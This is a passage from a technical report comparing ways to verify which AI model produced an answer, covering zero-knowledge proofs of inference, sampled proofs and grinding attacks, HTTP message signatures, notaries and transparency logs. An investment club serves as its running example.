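Batching also makes each customer wait longer. *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a different method that shares the model's name, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one request by itself. In a batch, it uses less GPU time per request, but the whole batch takes almost four minutes.

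If the club checked only one token, that might cover the word "Buy", but the members would not know whether the model had stopped there. They would also have to do without random sampling.

A longer answer would need one default proof per token, or about 3.8 gigabytes of proofs for 200 tokens. FlashProve's looser test, which also accepts tokens that the model did not rate most likely, can instead check a whole reply in one proof. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers found no measurable difference in speed.

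A provider that serves the usual floating-point version of the model would need the looser test. Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers took 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference and found none that matched the integer model's first choice at every position. This is unsurprising, because if the two versions differ at 6.8 per cent of positions, and each position is independent of the others, a 100-token reply matches throughout with a probability of 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about 0.09 per cent.

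The 1,024-token window is another obstacle. It would hold the club's short question about one share, but not the 47-kilobyte requests (roughly 12,000 tokens of English text) at the end of Grigor and colleagues' test conversations. *Sable* can handle that length, and its context limit would also leave more room for a reasoning model, which can write thousands of tokens before it answers.

### Fifty times what?

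Solberg reports that a *Sable* proof of Qwen2.5-32B takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covers. For FlashProve, Help Net Security gives an overhead of about 72 times across all runs and 94 times at the heaviest load, while Song cites a range of 71 to 93 times. The developers calculated these ratios against different baselines, so *Sable*'s lower figures don't establish that its overhead is lower.

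A model reads a prompt much faster than it writes an answer. Solberg's serving software reads 4,096 tokens in 1.30 seconds, or about 0.3 milliseconds each, and then needs 37 milliseconds for every token it writes. His comparison includes 16 written tokens and uses his own integer software, which is slower than the programs most providers run. Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used serving program, and counted only prompt reading. It ran vLLM in FP8, a fast 8-bit floating-point format.

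Solberg's measurements make it possible to calculate the overhead of the same 92.5-second proof in several ways. SGLang is another widely used serving program.

| Inference used for comparison | Time | How many times longer the proof takes |
|---|---|---|
| Solberg's integer software, reading the prompt and writing 16 tokens | 1.86 s | 50 |
| SGLang in FP8, reading the prompt and writing 16 tokens | About 1.06 s | About 90 |
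| SGLang in FP8, reading the prompt only | 0.46 s | About 200 |

The last row comes closest to Anthropic's way of counting. By that measure, *Sable*'s overhead relative to ordinary inference is more than twice FlashProve's. Even when *Sable* proves four sequences together, its overhead is about 140-fold. The comparison is rough because the two systems ran different models on different GPUs, and *Sable*'s sequences were four times as long.

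An inefficient server can make a proof's overhead look smaller. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Solberg reports an overhead of only 17 times at 4,096 tokens, mainly because his software takes 201 milliseconds to generate each token with this model. The overhead is 41 times when compared with reading the prompt alone on the same software.

### What a proof would cost the club

Solberg calculates that, at a public rental price of $2.50 per hour for his type of GPU, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and one for 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. One 4,096-token proof for each of 250 trading days would cost the investment club about $16 a year and require about 35 gigabytes of storage. Neither these requirements nor a delay of a minute and a half per proof would trouble the club.

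But *Sable* is suitable only for open models, and a member can check those by recomputing the answer. If the provider serves Solberg's integer version, a member with the same GPU could repeat the run in 1.86 seconds for about 0.13 cents. One proof therefore uses as much GPU time as 50 recomputations and, on that basis alone, saves money only if more than 50 people want to check the answer. However, a member can verify the proof in 19 seconds on one processor core, without a GPU or a copy of the weights (about 33 gigabytes).

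For an open model, *Maverick* offers a less resource-intensive check to a client who takes part in the session. The client checks the server's matrix products as they arrive, using 3.3 gigabytes of stored data instead of the roughly 400 gigabytes of weights in Llama 4. The server does no work beyond the inference. The check presumably gives little assurance to someone who reads the record later, since that person would have to trust that the client carried it out.

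Recomputation is not an option with a closed model, so FlashProve's price is easier to justify there. If an H100 also cost $2.50 per hour, a batched proof for one 1,024-token request would cost about 0.65 cents. But the overhead is 72 to 94 times, so a provider that proved every request would need at least 72 proving GPUs for each GPU that now reads prompts.

Larger models and longer answers would add to the bill. Suppose that a closed model uses 100 billion parameters per token and that a request, including the model's reasoning, comes to 10,000 tokens. At FlashProve's 0.56 picoseconds, the proof would take one GPU

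0.56 × 10⁻¹² × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 560 seconds

The true figure would be higher, because FlashProve's measurements use short windows, in which attention accounts for little of the computation. Nobody has yet shown that its prover can handle a request of that length.

### What providers offer

In November 2026, Song wrote that clients still could not see what runs behind a commercial API. FlashProve has not yet changed this for Anthropic's customers. Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that Anthropic has revealed no plans to deploy it in its own products or those of other companies. Ticong reports that the public repository labels the code an unmaintained research artifact.

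*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions Anthropic's public commitment, which was only to develop a prototype. Workshop participants thought that proving which model version is running was feasible with current methods and commercially useful. The report adds that developers have their own reason to want such proofs, which could reveal tampering by an insider.

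The start-up Attestable has made stronger commercial claims. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company announced $20 million in funding at its launch in August 2026 and wrote that it had solved practical zero-knowledge proofs, a problem people had considered impossible. Attestable's technical post reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and labels the results as alpha benchmarks.

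The speed is believable. If each token uses all 31 billion parameters, 53 tokens per second corresponds to about 0.61 picoseconds per parameter per token, which is close to the results for *Sable* and FlashProve. But Attestable has not published its code, according to Infobae, so outsiders can't rerun the benchmark or check what its proofs establish. The headline speed could be the same whether a proof covers one token or a whole reply. Solberg and Anthropic have both released their code, so others can at least test their figures.

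The most likely early uses need few proofs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Infobae lists potential users from the company's paper, including safety evaluators who want to confirm that the model they test is the one on sale, and regulators who require providers to serve only approved models. FlashProve proofs for an evaluator's 1,000 test requests would take about two and a half hours on one H100, provided that each request fits in the 1,024-token window.

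## What is lost when only a sample of the computation is proved?

Proving every step of a reply takes tens to hundreds of times as long as computing it. Several groups have therefore designed systems in which the provider proves only a few randomly chosen steps. A sample can expose a provider that gets much of the computation wrong, but it cannot guarantee that the answer is right.

### Commit first, draw afterwards

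The provider runs the model, records the intermediate numbers (the *trace*) and publishes a commitment to all of them. A random draw then decides which steps to check, and for each one the provider shows that the recorded inputs lead to the recorded outputs. The draw must come after the commitment because a provider that knew the chosen steps in advance could compute only those correctly.

Suppose that a share s of the steps is wrong. One random draw lands on a correct step with probability 1 − s, and k independent draws all do so with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. The chance of catching the provider is therefore

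1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Cankaya's auditors use the same formula to choose among whole records. Ten draws catch the provider 99.9 per cent of the time if half the steps are wrong, but only 9.6 per cent of the time if one step in 100 is wrong.

*Sable* can rely on a few random checks of its commitment because its encoding spreads a change to one weight over more than half of the stored values. Lim and Yong point out in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) that a plain trace has no such encoding. A single wrong step can be caught only by checking that step, so if the sample misses it, a stronger proof of the sampled steps doesn't help.

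One wrong step can be enough to change the answer. Suppose the provider runs the first half of the model on the club's request, then runs the second half on numbers computed for another request of the same length, which told the model to answer "Buy". The switch between requests is the only false step. Every step after it is correct, including the last one, which produces "Buy".

### Retrying until the draw is kind

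With the Fiat–Shamir transform, a hash of the provider's own commitment determines which steps are proved. A cheating provider can therefore use *grinding*, which means repeatedly making trivial changes to the commitment until the sample misses every wrong step.

If one attempt succeeds with probability (1 − s)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of Q attempts succeeds is at most Q(1 − s)ᵏ. To keep this below a target error ε, the number of draws must satisfy

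k ≥ log(Q/ε) / log(1/(1 − s))

Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and aims for an error of 2⁻⁴⁰. With s = 0.5, each draw halves the cheat's chance, so 64 + 40 = 104 draws are enough. Without grinding, 40 would be enough. FlashProve-Next uses 105 draws because Song reserves half of the permitted error for other ways a proof could fail.

The sample consists of 105 draws from each of three pools, or 315 in total: the computation on the prompt, the computation for the reply, and the choice of each token. With a single pool, too few draws would land on the reply. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply has 500, the reply accounts for about 5 per cent of the work, so a provider could generate all of it with a cheap model and still do the other 95 per cent correctly.

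Lim and Yong tried grinding on GPT-2. They divided the model into chunks and falsified two of the 25 that could be drawn. Each draw selected ten chunks, which gave it a 65 per cent chance of catching the falsification. But a new attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, and the attacker needed three attempts on average. The longest of 200 trials took 16 attempts, or a fifth of a second.

The defence is to use a random number that nobody knows when the provider commits, such as the next output of a public randomness service. Someone must also register exactly one commitment per request before the number appears. Otherwise the provider could register a thousand commitments and later use whichever one suits the number, which would be another form of grinding. Lim and Yong leave this registration service to whoever deploys their system.

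Song offers a similar mode, in which the client or an auditor stores the provider's commitment before releasing a random seed. This mode needs 51 draws per pool, because it allows for only 2³⁰ attempts and accepts a larger error of 2⁻²⁰.

### Proving a few chunks

Lim and Yong's system commits to the numbers that pass between a model's chunks. It always proves the chunk that reads the prompt and the chunk that picks the answer, plus a random selection of the others. On TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of the 47 chunks took 277 seconds, while proving all of them took 1,256. Five of the seven were chosen at random from the other 45, so a single wrong chunk among those 45 would go undetected 89 per cent of the time.

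Lim and Yong's largest test used Llama 2 70B, which they divided into 163 chunks. The system committed to all the boundaries between chunks and proved five chunks in 21 minutes, and verification took 46 seconds. Only three of the five were chosen at random, so a single wrong chunk had a 3 in 161 chance of detection, or 1.9 per cent. They ran this test once, with room for only eight tokens, and the model took 13.5 hours to produce the trace.

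The system can also prove several requests together. Most of the proving time depends on the model's weights, so a proof for twelve short TinyLlama requests took 182 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for one. But all twelve requests share a single draw, so a wrong chunk left out of that draw goes undetected in all of them.

The prototype is unsuitable for the club as it stands. It is not zero-knowledge, so it could reveal a closed model's weights. Its cryptographic parameters are test values, and whoever generated them might be able to forge proofs. It also proves an integer surrogate of the model, and for TinyLlama the surrogate's most likely token matches the original's at about 85 per cent of positions. Most of the timings come from single runs. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, a company that plans to use the protocol in its network.

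### Following a path through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, do without proofs of arithmetic. The provider commits to all the activations, and the verifier then works backward from the output:

1. She picks one of the output numbers at random.
2. The provider opens that number, all the numbers in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
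3. She repeats the sum herself and compares the result with the opened number.
4. She picks one of the numbers that fed into the sum and checks it in the same way, until she reaches the input.

Isolated random checks worked less well than checks along a path. In the experiments, two models' activations typically differed only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path always starts at the output and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't alter.

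Since the provider mainly has to hash numbers and open a few of them, the developers report proving times in milliseconds instead of minutes. In return, the method assumes *separability*, meaning that if two models give substantially different outputs, their activations also differ measurably. Tests on image classifiers and on Llama 2 7B supported this assumption. The developers also tried three ways of forging a trace, and none succeeded on any of the millions of paths they tested. The paper has passed peer review.

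The assumption offers little protection against a lightly quantised copy, whose outputs may be very close to the original's. A careful forger is also hard to catch. If a provider changes a single number in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting it, and the verifier would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of finding it. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary forgeries in language models as an open problem. Their method also reveals the weights along each path, which limits it to models whose owners accept that disclosure.

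### Cheaper commitments

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, preprint, February 2026) reduces the computation needed for the commitment itself. Earlier schemes of this type treat the data as one long list and fit a polynomial to it, while this one arranges the data in a multidimensional grid. In one test, fitting a polynomial to 4,096 values took 4.1 seconds for a list and 0.125 seconds for a two-dimensional grid. For LLaMA2, the paper reports that the method adds 0.97 per cent of the inference time for the provider and 0.12 per cent for the verifier.

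These percentages don't provide the guarantee that a proof of the computation does. Opening a commitment shows that the provider hasn't changed a number since committing to it, but not that the model produced the number. Baser and colleagues say that the verifier catches a wrong output only with some probability, which depends on how she draws her challenges. She concentrates on the layers ranked most critical to the output. If the provider can calculate the same ranking, it can tamper with a layer ranked near the bottom, which she is less likely to check.

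### Tolerating honest rounding

FlashProve-Next is for providers that want to keep their weights secret and go on serving their usual floating-point model. Song allows each sampled operation a *rounding tolerance* instead of using an integer surrogate.

While the model runs as usual, the provider's software records the inputs and outputs of its operations. For each sampled operation, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded inputs at much higher precision. The recorded output passes if it differs from the recalculated one by no more than rounding on the provider's hardware could have caused.

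In the earlier example, 0.4 is added twice to 100 with three significant digits. The exact total is 100.8. Each addition can be off by at most 0.5, so the tolerance is 1. The two honest results, 100 and 101, pass, while 104 fails.

The next check starts from the recorded output, whether that was 100 or 101, so errors don't accumulate across checks. Song also tried checking only once per layer, but for the model Qwen3-0.6B, the typical tolerance then grew to about 7 × 10⁸⁷ times the change the layer makes to the data. Such a check would accept almost anything, so the software has to record the inputs to every matrix product.

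In tests on two small models, all 392,928 honest operations stayed within tolerance. Errors in simulated 8-bit and 4-bit copies were typically 55 to about 2,100 times the tolerance. This is encouraging, because the black-box tests at Berkeley could hardly detect 8-bit copies.

An honest provider can still fail because of its settings. By default, PyTorch, a widely used program for running models, stores some partial sums at low precision. In Song's tests, this pushed honest results up to 39 times beyond the tolerance. Switching to settings that met the tolerance reduced serving speed by 1 to 3 per cent.

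Lim and Yong's deeper objection to local tolerances is that a provider might stay within every one and still change the answer. They cite Or Zamir, who constructed networks in which small deviations in each layer steer the final result. Song does not claim that the rules prevent this, and two runs that both satisfy them may produce different tokens.

### How far FlashProve-Next has got

FlashProve-Next is a preprint by one independent researcher, Song, who also made all the measurements. Song has completed proofs with a full set of draws only for Qwen3-0.6B. A proof with 315 draws for a 152-token sequence took 65 minutes on a gaming GPU and was 150 megabytes in size. A newer version of the software, with 153 draws and a faster GPU, produced an eight-megabyte proof in nine and a half minutes.

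Even the newer version, which proves only a sample, took about 103 times as long as the inference. FlashProve proves the whole computation for a far larger model with an overhead of 72 to 94 times, although its developers measured against a different baseline. Sampling has therefore not yet been shown to save time here. Much of the work in sampling goes into hiding which steps were selected and what they contained.

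Song used only six draws for Qwen3-4B, and for a model with 30 billion parameters, the software proved one component instead of a reply. The newer version also lacks a complete proof that it is zero-knowledge, because Song has not yet constructed the simulator needed to show that the proofs reveal nothing about the weights.

### Large frauds and small ones

Song's default thresholds are one half, so the guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation in a pool, or half of the tokens, breaks the rules. A provider can get just under half of the computation wrong in every reply, and the proved statement will still be true.

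The draws would often catch smaller frauds too, but a provider that grinds can escape them. The table applies the sampling formula to the 105 draws that check the choice of tokens.

| What the provider does | Share of tokens affected | Chance of detection at the first attempt | Average number of attempts to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces every second token | 50% | Practically certain | 4 × 10³¹ |
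| Replaces one token in five | 20% | Practically certain | 15 billion |
| Replaces one token in ten | 10% | 99.998% | 64,000 |
| Replaces one token in 100 | 1% | 65% | 3 |
| Changes the last word of a 500-token reply | 0.2% | 19% | 1.2 |

An attempt can require only changing one random value in the commitment and hashing again, so 64,000 attempts would not take long. Lowering the threshold to one tenth would require 691 draws per pool, and Song estimates that proving would then take 6.6 times as much work.

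Routing a request to a cheaper model is the easiest fraud to catch, because it makes nearly every step wrong. A sample is therefore almost as good as a full proof against it. When Song substituted Qwen2.5-0.5B for Qwen3-0.6B, all of the computation counted as wrong.

The last row of the table is more worrying for the club. Suppose the model reasons honestly for 499 tokens and concludes "Hold", and someone at the provider who owns the share changes that word to "Buy". The sample misses the edit 81 per cent of the time at the first attempt. Song explicitly excludes such edits from the guarantee because they save no computation. FlashProve's default proof fully covers only one output token, so it would expose this edit if the provider had to prove the final word.

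A sample can also miss frauds that do save computation. Zero times any weight is zero, so a provider can skip a layer, record zeros, and pass every check of that layer's matrix products. In one test, this saved 38 per cent of the computation, but only 0.01 per cent counted as wrong. Song now counts a step as wrong if any step it depends on, up to three back, is wrong. This raises the share counted as wrong to 38 per cent according to the preprint's text, or 98.7 per cent according to one of its tables, and only the higher figure exceeds the default threshold.

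The new rule doesn't stop a more elaborate version, in which the provider blanks out the data about the prompt after the first few layers. Song estimates that this could save about 70 per cent of the work of reading the prompt, with only about 4 per cent counted as wrong. The preprint treats the trick as too exotic to guard against, and nobody has measured how much it would damage the answers.

### Repeated audits and penalties

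If a provider cheats in the same way every day, even a weak check will eventually catch it. If each audit has a 3 in 161 chance of detecting the cheating, as in Lim and Yong's 70B test, the chance of detection reaches 50 per cent after 37 independent audits and 95 per cent after 160. A club that trades on 250 days a year and runs one audit each trading day would reach 95 per cent in about eight months. But a provider that changes only one answer, on one morning, has just a single 3 in 161 chance of being caught.

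A penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. Let g be what the provider gains by cheating once, a the chance of an audit, p the chance that an audit detects the fraud, and F the penalty. A provider that cares only about money needs to expect a loss, so

a × p × F > g

Routine cost-cutting is easy to deter with a penalty. Song suggests proving about 1 per cent of replies to keep the cost down. If routing to a cheaper model saves a tenth of a cent per reply, and an audit almost always detects it, any penalty above ten cents for each failed audit is enough to make the switch unprofitable.

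A false "Buy" might be worth $10,000 to someone at the provider. If an audit covers one request in ten and each audit has a 3 in 161 chance of finding the wrong chunk, the penalty would have to exceed about $5.4 million to deter it. Few providers would accept that penalty in a contract with an investment club.

Someone also has to enforce the penalty. If the draw selects a reply that the provider can't prove it computed correctly, the provider can withhold the proof and blame a crash, so a missing proof has to count as a failed audit after some deadline. The provider must then keep the trace of every reply until that deadline passes. A strict rule also penalizes honest mistakes. A provider that had left PyTorch on its default setting would have failed Song's check even though it was running the model it advertised.

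## Would a proof of inference also make the notary unnecessary?

If the provider sends a full proof with every reply, the members no longer have to trust the inference host about the computation. Whether they still need the notary depends on what they want to know, because the notary attests only to which server sent the bytes and when, not to the computation.

### When only the model matters

Some members may only care that the advertised model, rather than the treasurer, chose to buy. The treasurer publishes the request, the reply and a proof that ties both to a nonce and the model commitment, and each member checks the proof on her own computer without needing a witness. A web session needs a witness because the treasurer holds the key that makes the server's tags, but proofs have no such key. Even if the treasurer, notary and provider conspired, they could not prove a "Buy" when the committed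 model's answer to that request and nonce is "Hold", except with the tiny probability that the soundness error allows.

The server that delivered the reply also doesn't matter. For Song, anyone who has the model commitment, the request, the visible reply and the proof counts as a verifier, so a verifier doesn't need the server's address. A reseller could pass on a reply with its proof, and the club would have the advertised model's answer even if the reseller had no right to sell it.

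A nonce that contains that morning's public random number rules out an earlier proof, just as it rules out an earlier session with a notary. But the proof doesn't show that it was made by any particular time, so the treasurer could wait until evening, see how the share had moved, and then decide whether to publish the morning's "Buy". The club could rule this out without a notary's clock by requiring him to put a hash of the record on a public blockchain before the market opens.

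### When the sender matters

Suppose the treasurer bills the club for a provider's hosted service but runs the same open model at home. His proofs are valid wherever he runs the model, so the club can't use them to detect the false invoice.

A court might face a similar problem when a plaintiff claims that a company's chatbot gave her dangerous advice. If the model's weights are public and she picks the nonce, she can try thousands of nonces until the model produces something harmful, then prove that the model computed it, even if the company never sent it.

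With a closed model, a proof gives some indirect evidence of origin, because only someone with access to the weights can make one. That means the provider, a cloud company that hosts the model under licence, or someone who stole the weights. This evidence may be enough for an investment club, but it is weaker than a notary's attestation because it doesn't show that the reply passed through the provider's public service.

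Members who want to know both the model and the sender need both the proof and the transcript, and must check that the two concern the same exchange. The transcript contains text and the proof covers tokens, so a member's software has to convert the transcript's request and reply to tokens and compare them with those in the proof. Otherwise the treasurer could pair a genuine transcript of one exchange with a genuine proof of another.

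A proof of inference can therefore remove the need to trust the inference host, but verifiers must still trust the notary. Removing the need for the notary takes a separate change that only the provider can make.

### Servers that sign their own replies

If the provider signed its replies with a private key, the treasurer could not forge one, and the members would not need a notary to tell them where a reply came from. The web already has a standard format for this, RFC 9421, which Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024), in *HTTP Message Signatures*, define for the requests and responses that web clients and servers exchange. Each such message has a body and, ahead of it, a set of labelled fields. The club could use the format as follows:

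1. Trader-07 puts a hash of the request's body into a field called Content-Digest. In another field it asks for a signature that includes a nonce, which the club takes from a public randomness service.
2. The provider writes its reply and puts a hash of the reply's body into the response's own Content-Digest field.
3. The provider lists what it will sign: the status and hash of the response, the address, path and hash of the request, the nonce, and the time.
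4. It writes these items as lines of text in a fixed order and signs the text.
5. Later, a member rebuilds the text from the saved request and response and checks the signature against the provider's public key.

The request's hash prevents the treasurer from attaching a signed "Buy" to a different question.

A provider could follow the standard and still give the club nothing useful. The signature covers a message's body only if the signer includes a hash of it, and the signer also supplies the time. Backman and colleagues also count codes made with a shared key as signatures, and a shared key would again allow the forgery that made the notary necessary.

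Server signatures also make it harder to hide part of a request than a notarised transcript does. A member who checks the hash of the request needs the whole body, including the club's cash balance. The treasurer can leave out the API key if it is sent in an unsigned field, but to hide the balance he would need a zero-knowledge proof that the body containing it matches the signed hash.

### What signing would require of providers

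RFC 9421 leaves many choices open, such as which parts to sign and where to find the key, and an industry has to settle them before its signatures mean the same thing everywhere. In June 2025, Reclaim Protocol, a company that works on web proofs, circulated a petition asking regulators to mandate the standard for responses that contain users' data. Richer (2025), one of the standard's editors, replied that a mandate would have to refer to a more detailed set of rules, built on the standard, that settles how a reader finds the signer's key, among other things. "Otherwise I can just claim that I signed something", he wrote, and nobody could check the signature.

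*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), an individual's draft from August 2026, proposes rules of this kind for AI providers. It is modelled on the methods that email services use to detect forged senders. A public register lists each provider's addresses and signing keys, and a DNS record under the provider's own domain points to its entry. The provider also declares whether it signs every reply. If it says it does, the treasurer can't excuse a missing signature by saying that the provider doesn't always sign.

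When a provider sends a long reply in pieces, it can't sign the whole text until the model has finished. Flores therefore has the provider send two signatures. The first covers the model's name and the request, so that the client can reject a reply from the wrong source before displaying any of it, and the second covers the finished text.

What a signature proves can depend on small details of the format. EigenLabs' *Verify Signature* explains that the EigenAI service joins a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output without separators, then signs the result, so the signature doesn't fix where the prompt ends. If the treasurer added "Buy, because" to the end of the club's question and the model finished the sentence, he could later present those two words as the start of the model's answer, and the signature would still match. Flores avoids this by signing a separate hash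 of the request and the length of the reply.

### How far signing has got

The evidence on adoption is mostly anecdotal, but it all suggests that signed replies are rare. In *sign your outputs*, the blogger meawoppl (2026) wrote in March that the major AI companies could sign their outputs immediately but had not done so. In *Feature request*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum asks for either a signature or a page on OpenAI's site that would confirm what the API returned. RFC 9421 has been slow to spread elsewhere too. In *RFC 9421 HTTP signatures in 2026*, someone who runs a test program for a network of independent social media servers reports that almost all the servers still sign with an older draft.

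Signatures in the other direction, on requests sent to websites, are more common. Websites want to know which automated visitors are genuine. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has let operators identify their programs by signing outgoing requests (*Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program*, 2025). *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a shared method in which each operator publishes its keys at a fixed address. A working group of the IETF, an internet standards body, adopted a version of it in September 2026, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*.

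OpenAI already uses such signatures for requests from its Operator agent. Castle, a security company, has a guide called *How to Authenticate OpenAI Operator Requests Using HTTP Message Signatures*, which shows websites how to check those requests against a key that OpenAI publishes. The signatures identify who sent a request to a website, not what a model answered, so they don't help the club. But OpenAI's use of them suggests that the lack of signed replies isn't mainly a technical problem.

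### Why the host would keep its role

A provider can put a valid signature on a false model name, as Flores acknowledges, so some advocates of signing claim too much for it. meawoppl writes that a signed output proves that a specific model produced it, and EigenLabs tells customers that a valid signature shows the model to be authentic. AntSeed, a marketplace whose sellers sign their responses, warns buyers that a signed model name can be false and suggests that they test the model separately.

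With EigenAI, someone else can also check the model by repeating the run exactly. The signature then identifies who made the claim, and the rerun tests whether it is true.

If a provider both signed its replies and proved the inference behind them, the members would no longer need the notary or have to trust the inference host. With only a signature, they would still have to trust the host, and with only a proof, they would still have to trust the notary.

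### A price that no model can confirm

Suppose the club's rule is to buy only below 40, and the share costs 52, but the treasurer enters 39. The advertised model outputs "Buy", which is the correct answer for the price he entered. The provider signs the reply and proves the computation, and every check succeeds. No proof about a model can show that its input was true, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside data from the guarantee.

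The price therefore needs separate evidence. The stock exchange could sign it, together with the share's name and the time, so that the treasurer couldn't substitute another share's price or yesterday's. If the exchange doesn't sign, a witness has to vouch for the connection to its website, as the TEE proxy does in VeriTrade. Blockchain developers call the difficulty of bringing in outside facts the "oracle problem". The TLSNotary project says its software doesn't solve this problem by itself, because users still have to trust a notary, though they can identify and replace it.

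The problem is harder when the provider's server looks up the price, as it does for a model with web search. Trader-07 takes no part in that connection, so it can't supply evidence about it. The provider is the client of the exchange's website and could forge what the website returned. Song's design also allows search results to stay hidden, and then the members wouldn't know what price the model had read.

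In *Proof of Provenance for Web Retrieval*, a request to Venice, the AI service with an encrypted tier, Martin suggests a remedy. The provider's search program would share the key of its connection with the customer, who would act as the notary. This would protect a customer who asks for herself, but in the club the customer is the treasurer, so the members would have to trust that he had not colluded with the provider. Martin expects signed web pages to be the simplest solution eventually, but thinks their adoption will take several years.

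### Pinning the model commitment

A proof is only as informative as the commitment the member compares it with. She has to pin this value in her software in advance, much as she pinned the notary's key, and somebody has to give her the correct value.

For an open model, she can calculate it herself. Solberg requires two values, one for the weights and one for the tables and other constants, and anyone can derive both from the published model and the program that converts it to integers. Otherwise, she can rely on several people who have derived them independently.

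Nobody outside the provider can recalculate the commitment to a closed model, so the provider could commit to a cheap model, publish the value under an expensive model's name, and still give a valid proof for every reply. The members would know that the same model answered each morning, but they would have only the provider's word that it was the advertised one.

An independent evaluator can supply some of the missing evidence. She sends the service test questions, requires a proof with each answer, and publishes the score alongside the commitment. A member who sees the same commitment in the club's proofs knows that the model that earned the score also answered the club's questions, whatever the provider calls it.

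This works only if the provider gives everyone the same commitment. A *transparency log* helps ensure that. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove or change them without detection. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole list. To show that the list contains a commitment, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. For a million entries this takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose certificates that an authority should not have issued.

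If the provider must log every commitment, it can't secretly give the club one value and the evaluator another. The members can also see when the model changed. But the log's operator might show different lists to different people, so independent parties have to compare their copies of the final hash. The log also records only what the provider published, not whether the model is any good.

### Software, setup and seeds

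Proof systems are complicated enough that bugs in the verifier are a serious risk. Computer-checked mathematics removes part of that risk. Besides the FlashProve team's work in Lean, Song has written 28 Lean modules containing 696 definitions and theorems, with no steps left unproved. Song also labels each technical claim by whether it rests on a Lean proof, a written proof, an assumption or a measurement. *Sable* has no machine-checked proof of its protocol, which Solberg lists as future work.

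Even if the theorem is correct, the program may have bugs. Song provides two separate verifiers, one in Rust and one in Python. If a member runs both and they disagree, at least one has a bug. Both could still accept a false proof, but that is less likely when different people wrote them.

Developers should also test a verifier with false proofs. Backman and colleagues give this advice about signatures, because a program with its checks switched off will still accept every genuine signature. Song's newest software passed all 14 of its cheating tests, but these were the developer's own tests.

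Some proof systems need a *trusted setup*, in which somebody calculates public parameters from a secret number. Anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs. The test parameters in Lim and Yong's prototype have this weakness. The usual remedy is for many people to create the parameters together, each adding a secret and then deleting it, so that one honest participant is enough to prevent forgery. *Sable* and FlashProve avoid the problem because they build their commitments from hashes. Song's "setup proof" is a one-time proof that the committed model is well formed, not a trusted setup.

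The seed is the remaining weak point, even when the nonce comes from a public randomness service. In *Sable*, the seed also depends on a hash of the prompt, so any change to the request gives a new random draw. Suppose the club's rules let the treasurer use any of ten prices from the past few minutes, and the model answers "Buy" to each with a probability of 0.3. If he tries all ten, he has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one "Buy". With an open model he can do this on his own computer, and the provider will have no record of it. The club has to fix the exact time of the price and every other part of the request before the service publishes the nonce.

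The members must also trust the randomness service, because its operators could tell the treasurer the number while he can still adjust the request. To guard against this, the provider could commit to a secret number beforehand, and the club could hash the two numbers together. The treasurer would then need help from both the service and the provider. But the provider could refuse to reveal its number when it disliked the result, so the club would have to count a refusal as a failure.

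### Unpublished answers and bad advice

A proof does make one kind of selective publication harder. Each ordinary session with a notary brings a new random draw. But with a full proof, a fixed request and a nonce he can't choose, the treasurer gets the same answer however often he asks.

The treasurer can still withhold that answer. Grigor and colleagues limit their guarantees to results that the host eventually delivers, and the same limit applies to every proof of inference. A rule requiring a record every morning would reveal that one was missing, but if the treasurer says the server was down, no proof can show whether he is lying.

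A proof also does not show that the answer is right. If the provider had trained its model to recommend shares it owned, it could still produce a valid proof for each recommendation. The members would have to judge the model by its record, as they would a human adviser.

### Which method supports which claim?

The table assumes that the notary, the provider's signing key and the hardware are sound, that the TEE runs the model, and that the proof covers the full statement. "Model identity" means that the expected weights produced the reply, and "correct computation" means that the server applied them as promised.

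| Method | Origin | Time | Model identity | Correct computation | External data | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notary | Yes | Yes, by the notary's clock | No | No | Shows the source, with a separate session for the data | Only if the notary numbers all of the client's sessions |
| Server signature | Yes | By the provider's clock | No, only a signed claim | No | Shows the source, if the source signs its data | No |
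| TEE | Shows a genuine chip, not who runs it | Not before the nonce, if the signed report or receipt includes one | Yes, if the measured software checks the weights | Yes, if the measured software is correct | Shows the source, if a TEE fetches the data | No |
| Recomputation | No | No | Yes, for a checker with the weights | Yes, exactly or within a tolerance | No | No |
| Proof of inference | No, though a closed model narrows the field | Not before the nonce | Yes, relative to the pinned commitment | Yes, up to the soundness error | No | No, though asking the same question again gains nothing |
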